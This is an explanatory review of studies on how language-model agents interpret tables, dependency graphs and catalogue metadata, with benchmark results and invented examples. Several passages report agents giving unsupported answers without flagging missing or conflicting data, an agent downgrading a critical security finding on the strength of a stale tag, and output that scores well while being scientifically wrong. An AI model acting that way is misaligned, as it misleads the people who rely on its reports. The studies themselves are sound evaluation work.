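# How reliably language-model agents interpret tables, graphs and metadata

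## Tables, graphs and metadata as evidence for a language model

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that works in several steps and can call tools, such as a database query or a code interpreter. The harness is the program that feeds the model data and carries out its tool calls. Companies now give agents a good deal of routine analysis. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's data platform serves more than 3,500 employees and holds 70,000 datasets, and that staff ask an agent questions about it in ordinary language. Much of what such agents read is tables, graphs and metadata rather than prose. An agent may have to use these to judge whether a security warning is real, how serious it is, or which component brought a service down.

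A table arranges records in rows and their attributes in columns, so a cell has meaning only when read with its row and header. A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. In a dependency graph, the nodes are components (services, libraries, database tables), and each link runs from a component to something it relies on. Metadata are data that describe other data, systems or people, such as owners, dates, status fields, roles and column descriptions. Many organisations keep them in a data catalogue, an index of their tables. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (Zhang, Arık and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Google that is given a catalogue covering column names and types, written descriptions, quality measures, usage patterns, a glossary of business terms, and lineage (which tables a given table came from).

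The categories overlap. Lineage is both metadata and a dependency graph, and a database can store any graph as a two-column table. Tags and status fields are distinct because a person or script wrote them at some point, and what they describe can change afterwards without anyone updating them.

### In the prompt or through tools

The simplest way to give a model a table is to put the whole table in the prompt. Many tests of table reading do this, but *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that company tables rarely fit. The paper's Data Agent Benchmark spreads its data over four database systems (one dataset has 2,754 tables) and gives agents database and Python tools. An agent lists the tables, reads some column names, writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and gets a few rows back. It then writes another query or a script.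 Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 30 tool calls per question and GPT-5.5 about 13.

Graph queries work similarly. The agent asks for every component that relies on a given one, and the database follows the links to find them. Agents tend to get metadata both as supplied context and through queries. OpenAI's agent receives column types, lineage and written descriptions relevant to the question, and it can query the live warehouse when that context is missing or stale.

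Tools can do the counting and searching for the model, which helps because a database does not mix up columns. But the model still has to write the right query, and it still receives the result as text.

### What the text form hides

Serialisation means writing a table or graph out as a line of text so that a model can read it. Here is a small table of security findings, invented for illustration:

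| finding | library | version | severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | libmail | 1.0 | medium |
| 102 | libparse | 2.4 | critical |
| 103 | libimage | 3.1 | low |

Row by row, as comma-separated values (CSV), it becomes:

```
finding,library,version,severity
101,libmail,1.0,medium
102,libparse,2.4,critical
103,libimage,3.1,low
```

And column by column:

```
finding: 101 102 103
library: libmail libparse libimage
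version: 1.0 2.4 3.1
severity: medium critical low
```

In the first version, "libparse" and "critical" are on the same line, but "critical" can be identified as a severity only by matching the fourth value to the fourth header. In the second, the severity header is next to its values, but matching "libparse" to "critical" requires counting positions.

In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order in which a table is written out matters. They generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, wrote each one out both row by row and column by column, and asked three small models for a single value. Accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row form on tall tables (64 rows, 4 columns), and 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column form on wide ones (4 rows, 64 columns). The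 wrong answers had a pattern. When one model read wide tables row by row, it picked a cell from the correct row 69% of the time and from the correct column 4% of the time, where guessing would give 25% and 1.6%.

Larger models seem much less sensitive to format, though the tests on them compare markup styles, not row and column layouts. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tested eleven agents on HTML and Markdown tables. Seven did better with HTML, and the differences were generally modest. In *LTEM* (Kim, Kang and Jung, 2026), five large models averaged about 81% accuracy with each of CSV, Markdown and HTML. This is slightly odd, because most of the test tables had merged cells, and CSV and plain Markdown cannot express a merged cell or a header that spans several sub-headers. The choice of questions may explain part of the result, because Kim and colleagues kept only those that two small models had already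 answered as expected, which favours easy questions.

Sometimes the source table itself is misaligned. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) includes a table in which the column of blood-pressure readings has shifted down, so readings sit beside the wrong records. A model has to detect the shift before it computes anything.

Graphs lose something else. Take four components, again invented. The service `checkout` relies on `invoice-tools`, which relies on the library `libparse`, and `test-suite` relies on `libparse` too. An edge list gives one link at a time:

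```
(checkout, invoice-tools), (invoice-tools, libparse), (test-suite, libparse)
```

An adjacency list gives each component followed by what it relies on:

```
checkout: invoice-tools
invoice-tools: libparse
test-suite: libparse
libparse: none
```

Neither text states that `checkout` relies on `libparse`. A reader has to join two links to infer it, and in a graph with thousands of links those two may be pages apart. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that language models process sequences and often lack any explicit mechanism for relations. The order of the links also matters. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Serialization* that a sorted adjacency list keeps a node's neighbours in one block, while a reader of a shuffled edge list has to scan the entire list for each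 node or sort it first.

The direction of a dependency is easy to overlook. Both lists above group links by the component that depends on the other. This suits a reader who wants to know what `checkout` needs, but not someone assessing a flaw in `libparse`, who needs to know which components use it.

### Retrieval, computation and interpretation

Retrieval is finding the value in a cell, such as the severity of finding 102, which is critical. Computation is deriving a value from several cells, such as the number of critical findings or the sum of a column. Interpretation is deciding what the result means, such as whether finding 102 is urgent enough to wake an engineer.

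Only retrieval and computation questions can be answered from the data alone. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark of table understanding, uses lookups, arithmetic, comparisons and true-or-false checks, and its guide excludes any question whose answer can't be read or computed from the cells alone. This rule makes scoring straightforward but removes most interpretation from the test.

A model can retrieve values from a table accurately and still fail to combine them. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment in which one of up to 60 columns contained the correct answer. The model copied that column almost without loss, although it failed at the ordinary task of combining thirty columns into a prediction. This result is in tension with the finding that small models lost the column in wide tables, but the tasks differ. The example rows in this experiment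 repeatedly show the same copying pattern, whereas Ma, Chithanar and colleagues asked for a single value by column name.

Agents with tools make fewer errors in choosing data than in planning and carrying out the analysis. GPT-5.5, the best agent in the main test of the Data Agent Benchmark, got 57% of questions right on a single try. Among the wrong answers from all three agents, 11% came from choosing the wrong data, 31% from a plan that could not have worked, and 57% from faulty implementation, such as a text pattern that was meant to find a publication year but matched part of an ISBN. These shares are rough, because a language model classified the errors and a human reviewer fully agreed with it in only 20 of 30 cases. Such errors may not produce an error message. Xu and colleagues list wrongly matched tables, misapplied filters and unhandled blanks as mistakes that can "silently invalidate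 results".

Language models can also mishandle bad values in a table even when those values are marked. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with a code tool on 154 table questions for which human reviewers had located the bad values. Accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher when the values had already been repaired than when they were only marked. Marking them made little clear difference compared with leaving them unmarked, because the models still had to work out whether to correct a value or drop the row, and they often failed to.

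An agent can misinterpret data and still produce output that works and scores well. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave two coding agents the data, code and papers from eight neuroscience studies on mice and asked them to convert the recordings into a common format. Every run produced a working file. Most of the mistakes were in scientific judgement, such as which trials to leave out, how to derive a quantity, or what a confusingly named variable stood for. In one run, the agent chose time steps so coarse that they erased much of the neural activity's dynamics, yet its file scored higher than the human reference on the follow-up task. Newer models and a better prompt raised the average score to 91% but did not eliminate such failures. The pattern is not limited to neuroscience. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on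 agents and found that strong results on sub-tasks do not reliably carry over to the whole task.

### Errors and scores

A finding is a claim that the evidence shows a problem: an attack, a defect, a broken rule. Suppose an agent goes through 100 warnings, and an expert's judgement, which serves as the reference answer, counts 20 of them as real. The counts are invented:

| | Real problem | No problem |
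|---|---|---|
| Agent reports it | 16 | 8 |
| Agent dismisses it | 4 | 72 |

The 8 are false alarms (false positives) and the 4 are misses (false negatives). Precision is the share of reported findings that are real, 16 out of 24, or 67%. Recall is the share of real problems that the agent reported, 16 out of 20, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

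F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays near the lower of the two. An agent that reported all 100 warnings would have 100% recall and 20% precision, for a simple average of 60% but an F1 of only 33%. Accuracy can also mislead, since an agent that dismissed all 100 warnings would be right about 80 of them, and its accuracy would be even higher where real problems are rarer.

A downgrade means giving a real finding a lower severity than the reference does, and the table of counts does not record it. Suppose the agent rated 3 of its 16 correct findings "low" where the expert had put "critical". Precision, recall and F1 would not change. But triage, the choice of which warnings to pass to a person and which to close, often depends on severity. If only high and critical findings go to a person, nobody sees those 3, and recall in practice drops to 13 out of 20, or 65%.

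Zhang and Branson had a Claude agent look for mistakes in 1,236 data-conversion decisions without a reference solution. It caught 45 of the 159 mistakes that a human evaluator had marked and raised 87 false alarms, for a precision of 34%, a recall of 28% and an F1 of 0.31. A second human evaluator, scored against the first in the same way, had an F1 of only 0.61.

### An invented example: the library with a "test" tag

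In a made-up case that uses the table and graph above, an agent has to rate finding 102, a flaw in `libparse` that lets an attacker run code. The table lists the severity as critical. The agent looks up the library in the data catalogue and finds the tag "test". It concludes that `libparse` runs only in tests, changes the rating to low and closes the finding.

The agent did both lookups correctly and had nothing to compute, but it misinterpreted the tag. Perhaps an engineer added the tag two years ago, when only the test suite used the library, and nobody updated it after `invoice-tools` began using the library too. A tag that may be out of date is weak evidence of where the library runs today.

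The dependency graph is better evidence, if the agent follows it far enough. A query for direct users returns `invoice-tools` and `test-suite`. Neither is a production service, so this half-check would seem to confirm the mistake. The check that catches it walks backwards from `libparse` through any number of links. With the links in a table named `depends_on`, the SQL is short:

```
WITH RECURSIVE users(name) AS (
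  SELECT component FROM depends_on
  WHERE relies_on = 'libparse'
  UNION
  SELECT d.component FROM depends_on d
  JOIN users u ON d.relies_on = u.name
)
SELECT name FROM users;
```

The query result now includes `checkout`, and one more lookup shows that `checkout` is the live service through which customers pay, which removes the reason for the downgrade. This does not prove that an attacker can reach the flaw, because `checkout` may never call the faulty function. Checking that requires reading the code. If the query had returned only `test-suite`, the tag would have had some support and a lower rating might have been fair.

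Two links is a short path by real standards. In December 2021 a severe flaw came to light in log4j, a logging library that a great deal of Java software relies on, and Google (2021) surveyed the main public repository of Java packages. In more than 80% of the affected packages the library lay more than one link away, and in most it lay five links down. (Google later cut its count of affected packages from over 35,000 to over 17,000, because one of the two log4j components turned out not to be vulnerable. The depth figures come from the first count.)

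An agent may not use the right tool even when it has it. Metadata Reasoner, the Google agent, calls its checking tools when a table's metadata are ambiguous. This saves effort, and in a test with deliberately corrupted tables, the agent avoided all of them. But the tag on `libparse` is clear and out of date, so a rule based on ambiguity might never trigger the check. It would be safer to base the check on the stakes, so that the agent follows the graph before a tag lowers a critical finding.

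### Kinds of study

Researchers use several study designs to look for failures like this one. A perturbation experiment changes one feature of the input, such as the tag, and holds the rest fixed, so that a change in the rating can be attributed to the tag. However, a table made for an experiment may look little like a company's. Tests of whole tasks on realistic databases measure how often agents reach the right answer, but finding out why they fail requires reading the trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent queried, received and concluded. Replays of past service failures and audits scored against an expert's are closer to working conditions, but their results depend on how good the recorded cause or the expert is. In simulated organisations, researchers can plant a role or a status field and watch whether the agent acts on it. Running one case repeatedly helps them distinguish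 a consistent error from a chance one, and comparing how sure a model says it is with how often it is right measures its calibration.

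## Experiments that change one feature of a table

Some perturbation experiments change the table without changing the right answer. Shuffling the rows leaves the total of a column the same. Blanking out a value that can be recomputed from two other columns also leaves the right answer the same, but the reader has to notice the blank and fill it. If nothing in the table can replace the value, the right response may be to give no answer. Language models with code tools cope fairly well with shuffled rows, much less well with values that need repair, and very badly with questions that can no longer be answered from the table.

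### Faults that a careful reader can repair

For the earlier experiment, *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), data scientists collected public tables, cleaned them by hand and wrote 53 questions about them. Experts then wrote 260 small programs, each of which introduces one of five kinds of flaw into a table: missing values, bad values (a placeholder such as 9999), outliers (a 10,000-dollar fare for a short taxi ride), inconsistent formats, or contradictions between cells (a ride that ends before it starts). Each program alters at most 10% of the rows and always affects data that the question depends on, so anyone who computes an answer without checking for the flaws gets a wrong answer or an error.

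Each program also produces a repaired table, which supplies the reference answer. The program corrects the value if it can be calculated from other cells, such as a body-mass index from height and weight, and otherwise drops the row.

Nine models took the test, with and without a Python tool. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for three of them with the tool:

| Model | Clean table | Missing | Bad values | Outliers | Formats | Contradictions |
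|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |

For these scores, the prompt had told every model to watch for all five kinds of fault. Code helps more with some repairs than others. o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time when the correct repair was to drop rows, and 44.8% when it had to work out a value from other cells. Gu and colleagues noticed that models with code often apply a stock routine, such as deleting every row with a blank, without identifying the fault.

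These models are from 2025, and current ones are much stronger. Every question in RADAR still has an answer, which a model can find by repairing the table. Writing better code and working longer should help models do that, but it is less clear that this would help when the question can't be answered from the table.

### Questions that the table can no longer answer

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, damaged tables beyond repair. They describe an analysis as a path of steps from the question to the answer. For each step k, F_k is 1 if the table's evidence for that step is accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 if it isn't. R_k is 1 if the model carries out the step correctly. The model can reach a supported answer only if

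F_1 R_1 × F_2 R_2 × … × F_K R_K = 1

so a single zero breaks the path. Seven of the benchmark's changes set some F_k to 0, and the model should then refuse or ask for clarification. Twelve others leave every F_k at 1 and alter only how the evidence looks, so the old answer still holds.

The altered tasks start from questions in two existing collections, AIDABench-QA (mostly Excel workbooks) and DABench (mostly CSV files). Language models picked a suitable change for each question, made it and checked it. Ten experts then reviewed the candidates, and a task was kept only if at least 90% of the votes were for "valid". This left 2,340 altered tasks, of which 1,205 are unanswerable. The experts could see the record of each change and the reason for it, so their votes confirm that the intended flaw is there. That is a bit weaker than confirming that someone who opened the file without seeing that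 record or reason would call the question unanswerable.

Eight models attempted the tasks with Python and a command line. An LLM judge, meaning a language model used to score another model's answers, then sorted the replies to unanswerable questions. A full refusal scores 1: the model declines or asks for clarification, gives the right reason and states no result. A partial refusal scores 0.5: the model recognises the problem but gives a speculative or substitute answer anyway. Everything else scores 0, including runs that end without a usable answer. On the unanswerable AIDABench-QA tasks, GPT-5.5 gave 12.99% full refusals and 20.46% partial ones, so its refusal score is

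12.99 + 0.5 × 20.46 = 23.22%

GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal in 66.55% of its replies. Claude Sonnet 5 gave nearly as many full refusals as GPT-5.5 (11.03%) but scored 15.57%, because it gave fewer than half as many partial refusals, which earn half credit. Much of GPT-5.5's lead on this collection therefore comes from partial refusals.

Averaged over both collections, GPT-5.5 came first with 24.21%. The other seven models scored between 6.04% and 14.92%.

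Scores depended heavily on the kind of damage. The eight models together scored 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when the evidence conflicted. In the conflict tasks, either a second record contradicts the first about the same fact, or two columns with different meanings have the same header. The models made about 2,850 attempts at the 356 conflict tasks, so 0.46% amounts to about 13 full refusals. No model scored above 1.54% on these tasks.

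Contradictions also cause trouble outside tables. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on documents with images and planted a caption that contradicted the correct evidence. Models abstained in 37.6% of these cases, about 37 points below the average for that set of documents but far above the 0.46% in TrustDABench. Contradictions seem to be hard in general, but the near-total failure may be specific to data analysis or to how TrustDABench sets up the conflict.

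In one published failure, a workbook had two columns headed "Total Score" after the researchers renamed one of them. GPT-5.5 compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. A Python library had automatically labelled the second column "Total Score.1", and the model treated the column without the suffix as the real one. It reported that 58.48% of staff were high performers, whereas the other column gives 69.79%.

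In the other case, Claude Sonnet 5 had to count range hoods in a ledger. Two rows described the same hood model with the same barcode range, but one listed a quantity of 43 and the other 25. The correct total was 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which row was right. Sonnet 5 added both rows and answered 1,176.

### Continuing along any route that runs

Shi and colleagues diagnose a "path-following bias", meaning that once a model finds a sequence of operations that runs, it keeps computing without going back to check whether the data justify that sequence. In 74.8% of the failures they counted, the model gave an unsupported answer without flagging the problem. The other failures include cases where the model recognised the problem but went ahead anyway, or ran out of steps.

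They also break down the 3,695 failures on AIDABench-QA by the stage at which the model should have stopped. The breakdown needs care, because each stage corresponds to one of the seven changes. A change that appears in many tasks will have a large share of the failures even if models handle it comparatively well. Dividing the failures by the number of attempts (tasks times eight models) corrects for this:

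| Change | Check that should have stopped the model | Tasks | Share of failures | Attempts without a valid refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary column absent | Matching the question to a column | 175 | 27.1% | about 72% |
| Two columns share a header | Spotting the ambiguous column | 92 | 19.6% | about 98% |
| Necessary values blank | Checking that the values suffice | 109 | 18.4% | about 78% |
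| Contradictory record added | Checking that records agree | 78 | 16.7% | about 99% |
| Evidence for a later step removed | Following dependencies between steps | 60 | 10.3% | about 79% |
| Necessary file removed | Checking that the input is complete | 32 | 4.5% | about 65% |
| Structural labels removed | Recovering what the labels meant | 16 | 3.3% | about 95% |

The task types rank quite differently by failure rate than by share of all failures. Missing columns account for the largest share mainly because they are the most common task. Removed structural labels account for the smallest share, yet models almost never refused in those cases. For example, the researchers merged a workbook with one sheet per month into a single sheet with no month column. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks of this type.

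The three changes with the highest rates all leave the table looking complete. A script can still find a column with the expected name and plausible numbers, so it raises no error, whereas a missing file or column tends to stop it. This pattern fits the diagnosis, but the figures show only where models failed to stop, not why. Nobody has tested, for instance, whether models refuse more often when a duplicate header makes the script crash.

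Models also sometimes answer when a file is missing. Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appear in both of two lists, found that one list was missing, and answered zero.

Suppose the findings table rates a flaw in the invented library `libparse` as critical in one row and, for the same version, as low in a later row. Both values are valid, and a query returns both. An agent that takes the last row downgrades a critical finding without flagging the change.

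### Stating an assumption instead of refusing

A human analyst who finds two "Total Score" columns might well pick one, say so in the first line of the report and carry on. This can be more useful to a busy client than a refusal, but the scoring gives such a reply at most half a point, and sometimes nothing. When GPT-5.5 worked on the merged monthly workbook, it grouped employees by the month they were hired and said so in its answer. The paper rightly presents this as a failure, since hiring dates don't show who was on the staff in a given month, but a reader could have caught the mistake because the answer disclosed the method.

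If partial refusals earned full credit instead of half, GPT-5.5 would average about 32% instead of 24%, and no other model would reach 19%. On conflicts, full credit could at most double the score, from 0.46% to 0.92%. The strict scoring therefore makes models look somewhat worse than they are, but it can't be the main reason for the result.

Reporting the behaviours separately is cleaner. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, sorts replies to incomplete requests into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing that information is missing. An unstated assumption is far worse than a stated one for someone who relies on the output, and a single average doesn't show how often each occurs.

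The benchmarks differ on what counts as the right answer. One TrustDABench task requires the average transaction amount over 21 suppliers after the researchers have blanked one amount. Gemini averaged the remaining 20, which counts as a failure. In RADAR, the reference answer requires dropping a row whose value cannot be recovered. Both rules are defensible, but a model that has learned to drop incomplete rows will score well on RADAR and badly on the TrustDABench task. What it should do depends on whether the user wants an exact figure or a good estimate. The conflict tasks are easier to defend, because each choice gives a different answer and the table offers no reason to prefer one. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for database questions, classes conflicting knowledge as ambiguous rather than unanswerable, because several valid queries exist and the user has to choose between them. A clarifying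 question is therefore the natural response, and TrustDABench gives full marks for one.

The LLM judge is another weak point. Shi and colleagues do not name the judging model or report how often it agrees with people. If it often mistook stated caveats for plain answers, the scores would be too low. A similar experiment that doesn't rely on a judge to interpret prose suggests that such errors don't fully explain the low scores. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2026) took 51 tasks in which an agent has to build a predictive model from a table. They renamed the column to be predicted, added a decoy column with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to something like "predict value". In the bicycle-hire task, for example, the count of hires became `val_1` and the decoy `val_2`. The original task's scoring program graded the predictions. Five agents, including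 GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the wrong column in 39% to 63% of tasks, about the rate expected from random guessing. They did not flag the ambiguity in any of those cases.

The prompt might also be at fault. Perhaps models would refuse more often if someone told them that the data could be broken. Shi and colleagues write that such warnings "can significantly improve" the refusal score, especially for stronger models, but that reliability stays low. They give no figure, in the main text or in the appendices. Other experiments do give figures, though none of them uses tables:

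- In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), agents had to answer questions that their search results could not answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained in 1.4% of cases on average, and an instruction in the prompt raised this to 17.3%. For three other models, the instruction raised abstention from 24.4% to 32.3%, while a search tool that itself refused raised it to 83.7%.
- In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), researchers withheld the evidence that an agent needed before acting. Three agents acted anyway in 23, 20 and 23 of 43 cases. After an explicit warning about missing support, they acted in 21, 20 and 21.

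A warning may therefore help a fair amount or hardly at all, depending on the model and the task, and it can also do harm. When Stoisser and colleagues let agents ask one clarifying question, which another model answered truthfully, the agents recovered much of their lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask about tasks that were already clear, and prompts that discouraged questions led them to guess without asking again. No combination of model and prompt avoided both problems. TrustDABench's refusal score would not detect needless questions because it covers only unanswerable tasks, so a model that refused every task would score 100%.

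Newer models ask for clarification more often, at least in one test. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) had agents operate a computer for simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model stayed at 5% or below. Asking did not always lead to success. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant and the simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed.

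### Changes that should make no difference

TrustDABench's other 1,135 tasks alter the table without changing the correct answer. The changes include shuffling rows or columns, replacing a header with a synonym, converting kilograms to grams (and updating the label), splitting one table into several that share a key, and adding columns that look relevant but aren't. Shi and colleagues take only the questions a model answered correctly in their original form and count how many of the altered versions it gets wrong, which separates sensitivity to the changes from inability to answer the question.

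Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest average rate of broken answers, 9.10% (11.76% on AIDABench-QA and 6.44% on DABench). GPT-5.5, the best at refusing, came sixth of eight with 13.23%. The small Qwen3-30B-A3B came last with 36.99%. These rates probably overstate the effect of the changes somewhat, because a model can get a question right by luck and then miss it on a second try with the same table. The study reports no repeat runs on unaltered tables to measure how often this happens.

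For all eight models, the most damaging change was to append rows that are not real observations. Each such row carries a label that says so, such as "summary", "simulated" or "control". In the invented table of security findings, the change would look like this:

| finding | library | version | severity | record_type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | libmail | 1.0 | medium | observation |
| 102 | libparse | 2.4 | critical | observation |
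| 103 | libimage | 3.1 | low | observation |
| 104 | libdemo | 1.0 | critical | simulated |

There is still only one critical finding, but a query that filters on severity alone returns two, and an agent that reports both raises a false alarm. The benchmark has only 64 tasks of this type, all selected because counting the extra rows gives a wrong result, so the selection accounts for some of the measured harm.

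Even so, models often make similar mistakes on unaltered tables. Hasegawa, Sampat and colleagues (2026), in *Data Analysis in the Wild*, tested models on government data and sorted the wrong answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash by cause. The largest group, 32.4%, came from conditions the question left unstated. In a typical case, the model added up the "male", "female" and "total" rows of a population table.

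Splitting or merging the sheets of an Excel workbook was the second most damaging change for seven of the eight models. Shuffling rows, shuffling columns and replacing headers with synonyms had comparatively little effect. The small effect of shuffling makes sense for a model that can run code, because a script that selects a column by name works the same whatever the order.

Order matters more when a model has to search the rows itself. Zhang and colleagues, who used RADAR's tables to compare marked and repaired values, also moved the faulty rows without changing their contents. They asked three models to list every row with an error relevant to the question. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows in 60.6% of cases when they were near the end of the table and 43.9% when they were near the beginning. For the other two models, the rate was about 12 points lower when the rows were near the beginning.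 Spreading the faulty rows out, with their average position fixed, lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points compared with keeping them close together. The effect of position was smaller when the models used code, but it went in the same direction.

One workflow inspects several shuffled copies of the table, pools the suspected errors and then guides the model through handling them. It raised accuracy by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, but it required extra model calls.

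Showing a model more of the table can also lower its accuracy. Hasegawa and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write code after seeing the column descriptions and the first ten rows, and it answered every question correctly in 30.8% of question sets. This fell to 27.5% with up to 200 rows in the prompt, and rose to 36.0% with a compact summary of each column, such as a list of its distinct categories.

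### Predicting labels from rows

All the tests so far ask questions about a table. The question states or implies a rule ("count the critical findings"), and the model has to apply it to the cells. In label prediction, the model instead sees rows with known labels, such as past security warnings that experts have marked as real or false, and has to label new rows. It has to infer the rule from the examples, and the answer appears nowhere in the table.

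In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Marta Garnelo and Wojciech Czarnecki compared Claude Opus 4.6 with eight standard statistical methods at predicting missing labels in tables. They gave the model the labelled and unlabelled rows in one prompt, with no tools. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always guessing the most common label, and 1 means they were as good as those of the best standard method on the original data.

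The researchers first had to rule out memorisation, because many classic datasets are widely available online with their labels. They removed every example of one class from the labelled rows, then asked the model to label members of that class. A model that learned only from the prompt would get these wrong, since the prompt never shows that label in use. The model recovered the labels of two famous datasets almost perfectly. The researchers kept 11 of 19 datasets after dropping those the model had memorised and those with nothing to learn.

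They then tested five possible explanations, one at a time.

To test whether the classes overlapped too much, the researchers moved one class away from the other in five steps until they no longer overlapped. Every standard method improved, and all of them succeeded by the last step. The model improved least and reached a score of only about 0.4.

Perhaps the CSV format hides the columns. But as described earlier, the model could copy the answer from a single column almost without loss.

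Rounding numbers to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference, even though the model processes long decimals as several fragments of text, which could cause errors.

Giving the model fewer rows to label at once did not raise its score. Splitting the rows into halves or quarters and sending each part separately gave scores of 0.412 and 0.407, against 0.422 for the full set.

The remaining feature to test was the number of columns, or input dimensions. Deleting columns would delete information, so Garnelo and Czarnecki used random projection, in which each new column is a random weighted sum of all the original ones. A moderate number of such columns preserves most of what a classifier needs. They made versions of each dataset with 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, up to the original number. As columns were added, the standard methods performed as well or better, but the model got worse.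 With about 16 or more columns, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common label.

The version with artificial data is more convincing. The researchers took points in a plane, each described by two numbers, and wrote them out as 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 columns, each a mixture of those two numbers. The extra columns therefore didn't change the information in the table. As the number of columns grew, the model's score fell rapidly, while the standard methods did as well as before or better.

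This seems to conflict with RADAR, where models without code did better on wide tables than on long ones of the same total size. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Answering a RADAR question usually requires only a few columns, so a wide table leaves fewer rows to go through, while a prediction may require all the columns together.

It is unclear why more columns make the model do worse. One possible reason is the amount of arithmetic. Sonar, one of the datasets, has 208 rows and 60 columns, and finding the closest labelled example to a single new row takes about 10,000 subtractions. A script does that instantly, but a model that has to write out its working as text, with a limit of 16,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply, cannot. The test with smaller batches is only weak evidence against this explanation, because even a quarter of the rows is far too much to work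 through in text. In two dimensions, where far less arithmetic is needed, the language model's labels matched those of a standard distance-based method on 91.6% of test points. On the full datasets, none of 252 standard models agreed with it on more than 64.8%.

The column experiments tested one model, without tools, on small datasets. Garnelo works for a company that builds specialised models for tables, and the paper recommends such models. An agent with Python and labelled examples can avoid the problem by fitting a standard classifier, though it may not try this. The result matters more for an agent that fetches thirty attributes of a warning and judges whether the warning is real by reading them. Even then the comparison is loose, because that agent can use general knowledge about attacks, while the experiments used anonymous numbers to which no such knowledge applied.

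The paper also compared the model's labels with its explanations. In 20 two-dimensional tasks, the model had to label points and state the rule it had used. Both the labels and the rule matched the true pattern in 6 tasks, and neither did in 10. In the other 4, the labels were largely right but the stated rule was wrong, so anyone who checked only the explanation would have rejected good predictions.

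## Whole analysis tasks on company databases and data catalogues

A company database is harder to read than a single table because people keep changing it. An engineer copies a table before a risky update and never deletes the copy. Someone adds a column in March, which leaves it empty for the January and February rows. The finance department announces in a memo that staff discounts don't count as revenue, but no column records the rule. New tables come into use before anyone describes them in the data catalogue. In the experiments with contradictory rows, nothing in the table showed which row was right. In a company, that information often exists, but the agent may have to find it in another table or a document.

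Researchers rarely have access to real company data, and a snapshot of a database doesn't show how it reached its present state. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues at Google, 2026) avoids both problems by simulating whole companies.

### A coffee shop with two sales tables

The running example is a coffee shop over 14 days. On day 3 the shop upgrades its menu and starts to record each customer's choice of milk, which leaves two tables. `transactions_v1` is a snapshot from the moment of the change, and nobody updates it again. `transactions` is the authoritative table, the one the shop maintains and relies on. Its new `milk_choice` column is blank for sales before day 3. On day 10 the shop adopts a policy on staff drinks, which appear in the table with a price of $0. A memo announces each change.

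Six invented sales are enough to show what can go wrong:

| sale | day | amount | milk_choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.50 | |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | |
| 3 | 4 | 5.00 | oat |
| 4 | 5 | 4.50 | whole |
| 5 | 11 | 5.00 | oat |
| 6 | 11 | 0.00 | oat |

The old snapshot contains only sales 1 and 2, without the last column.

Suppose the owner asks what share of customers' drinks had oat milk. The answer is 2 out of 3, or 67%, after leaving out the first two drinks, whose milk is unknown, and sale 6, which was a staff drink. A careful analyst would add that this covers only day 3 onwards. An agent that divides the oat rows by all rows gets 3 out of 6, or 50%. One that knows about the staff drinks but overlooks the blanks gets 40%, and one that handles the blanks but never finds the memo gets 75%. All four queries run without an error. If the owner asks for total takings instead, a query on the old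 snapshot also runs without an error, but it returns $9.00 when the right answer is $23.50.

### The simulator and its hidden log

To build a company with SynthCorp, a user describes the business and picks the difficulties to include. A language model proposes routine events, such as daily sales and weekly audits, and disruptions, such as a new column or a new accounting policy. After the user reviews the events, the system schedules them and carries them out one by one. For a single event, the system can change the tables, write a memo and update the catalogue, so the three are mostly consistent about what happened and when. When researchers instead corrupt an existing clean table, as in the previous section's experiments, no memo or catalogue entry records the change.

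Zhang and colleagues generated seven companies: three coffee businesses with 10, 100 and 1,000 operational tables, a music store, a bank, a logistics firm and an insurer. The largest, Retail-1000, has about 1,400 tables, including reports and snapshots, and about as many documents. Of the 256 tasks, 205 require both a database query and evidence from the documents or the catalogue.

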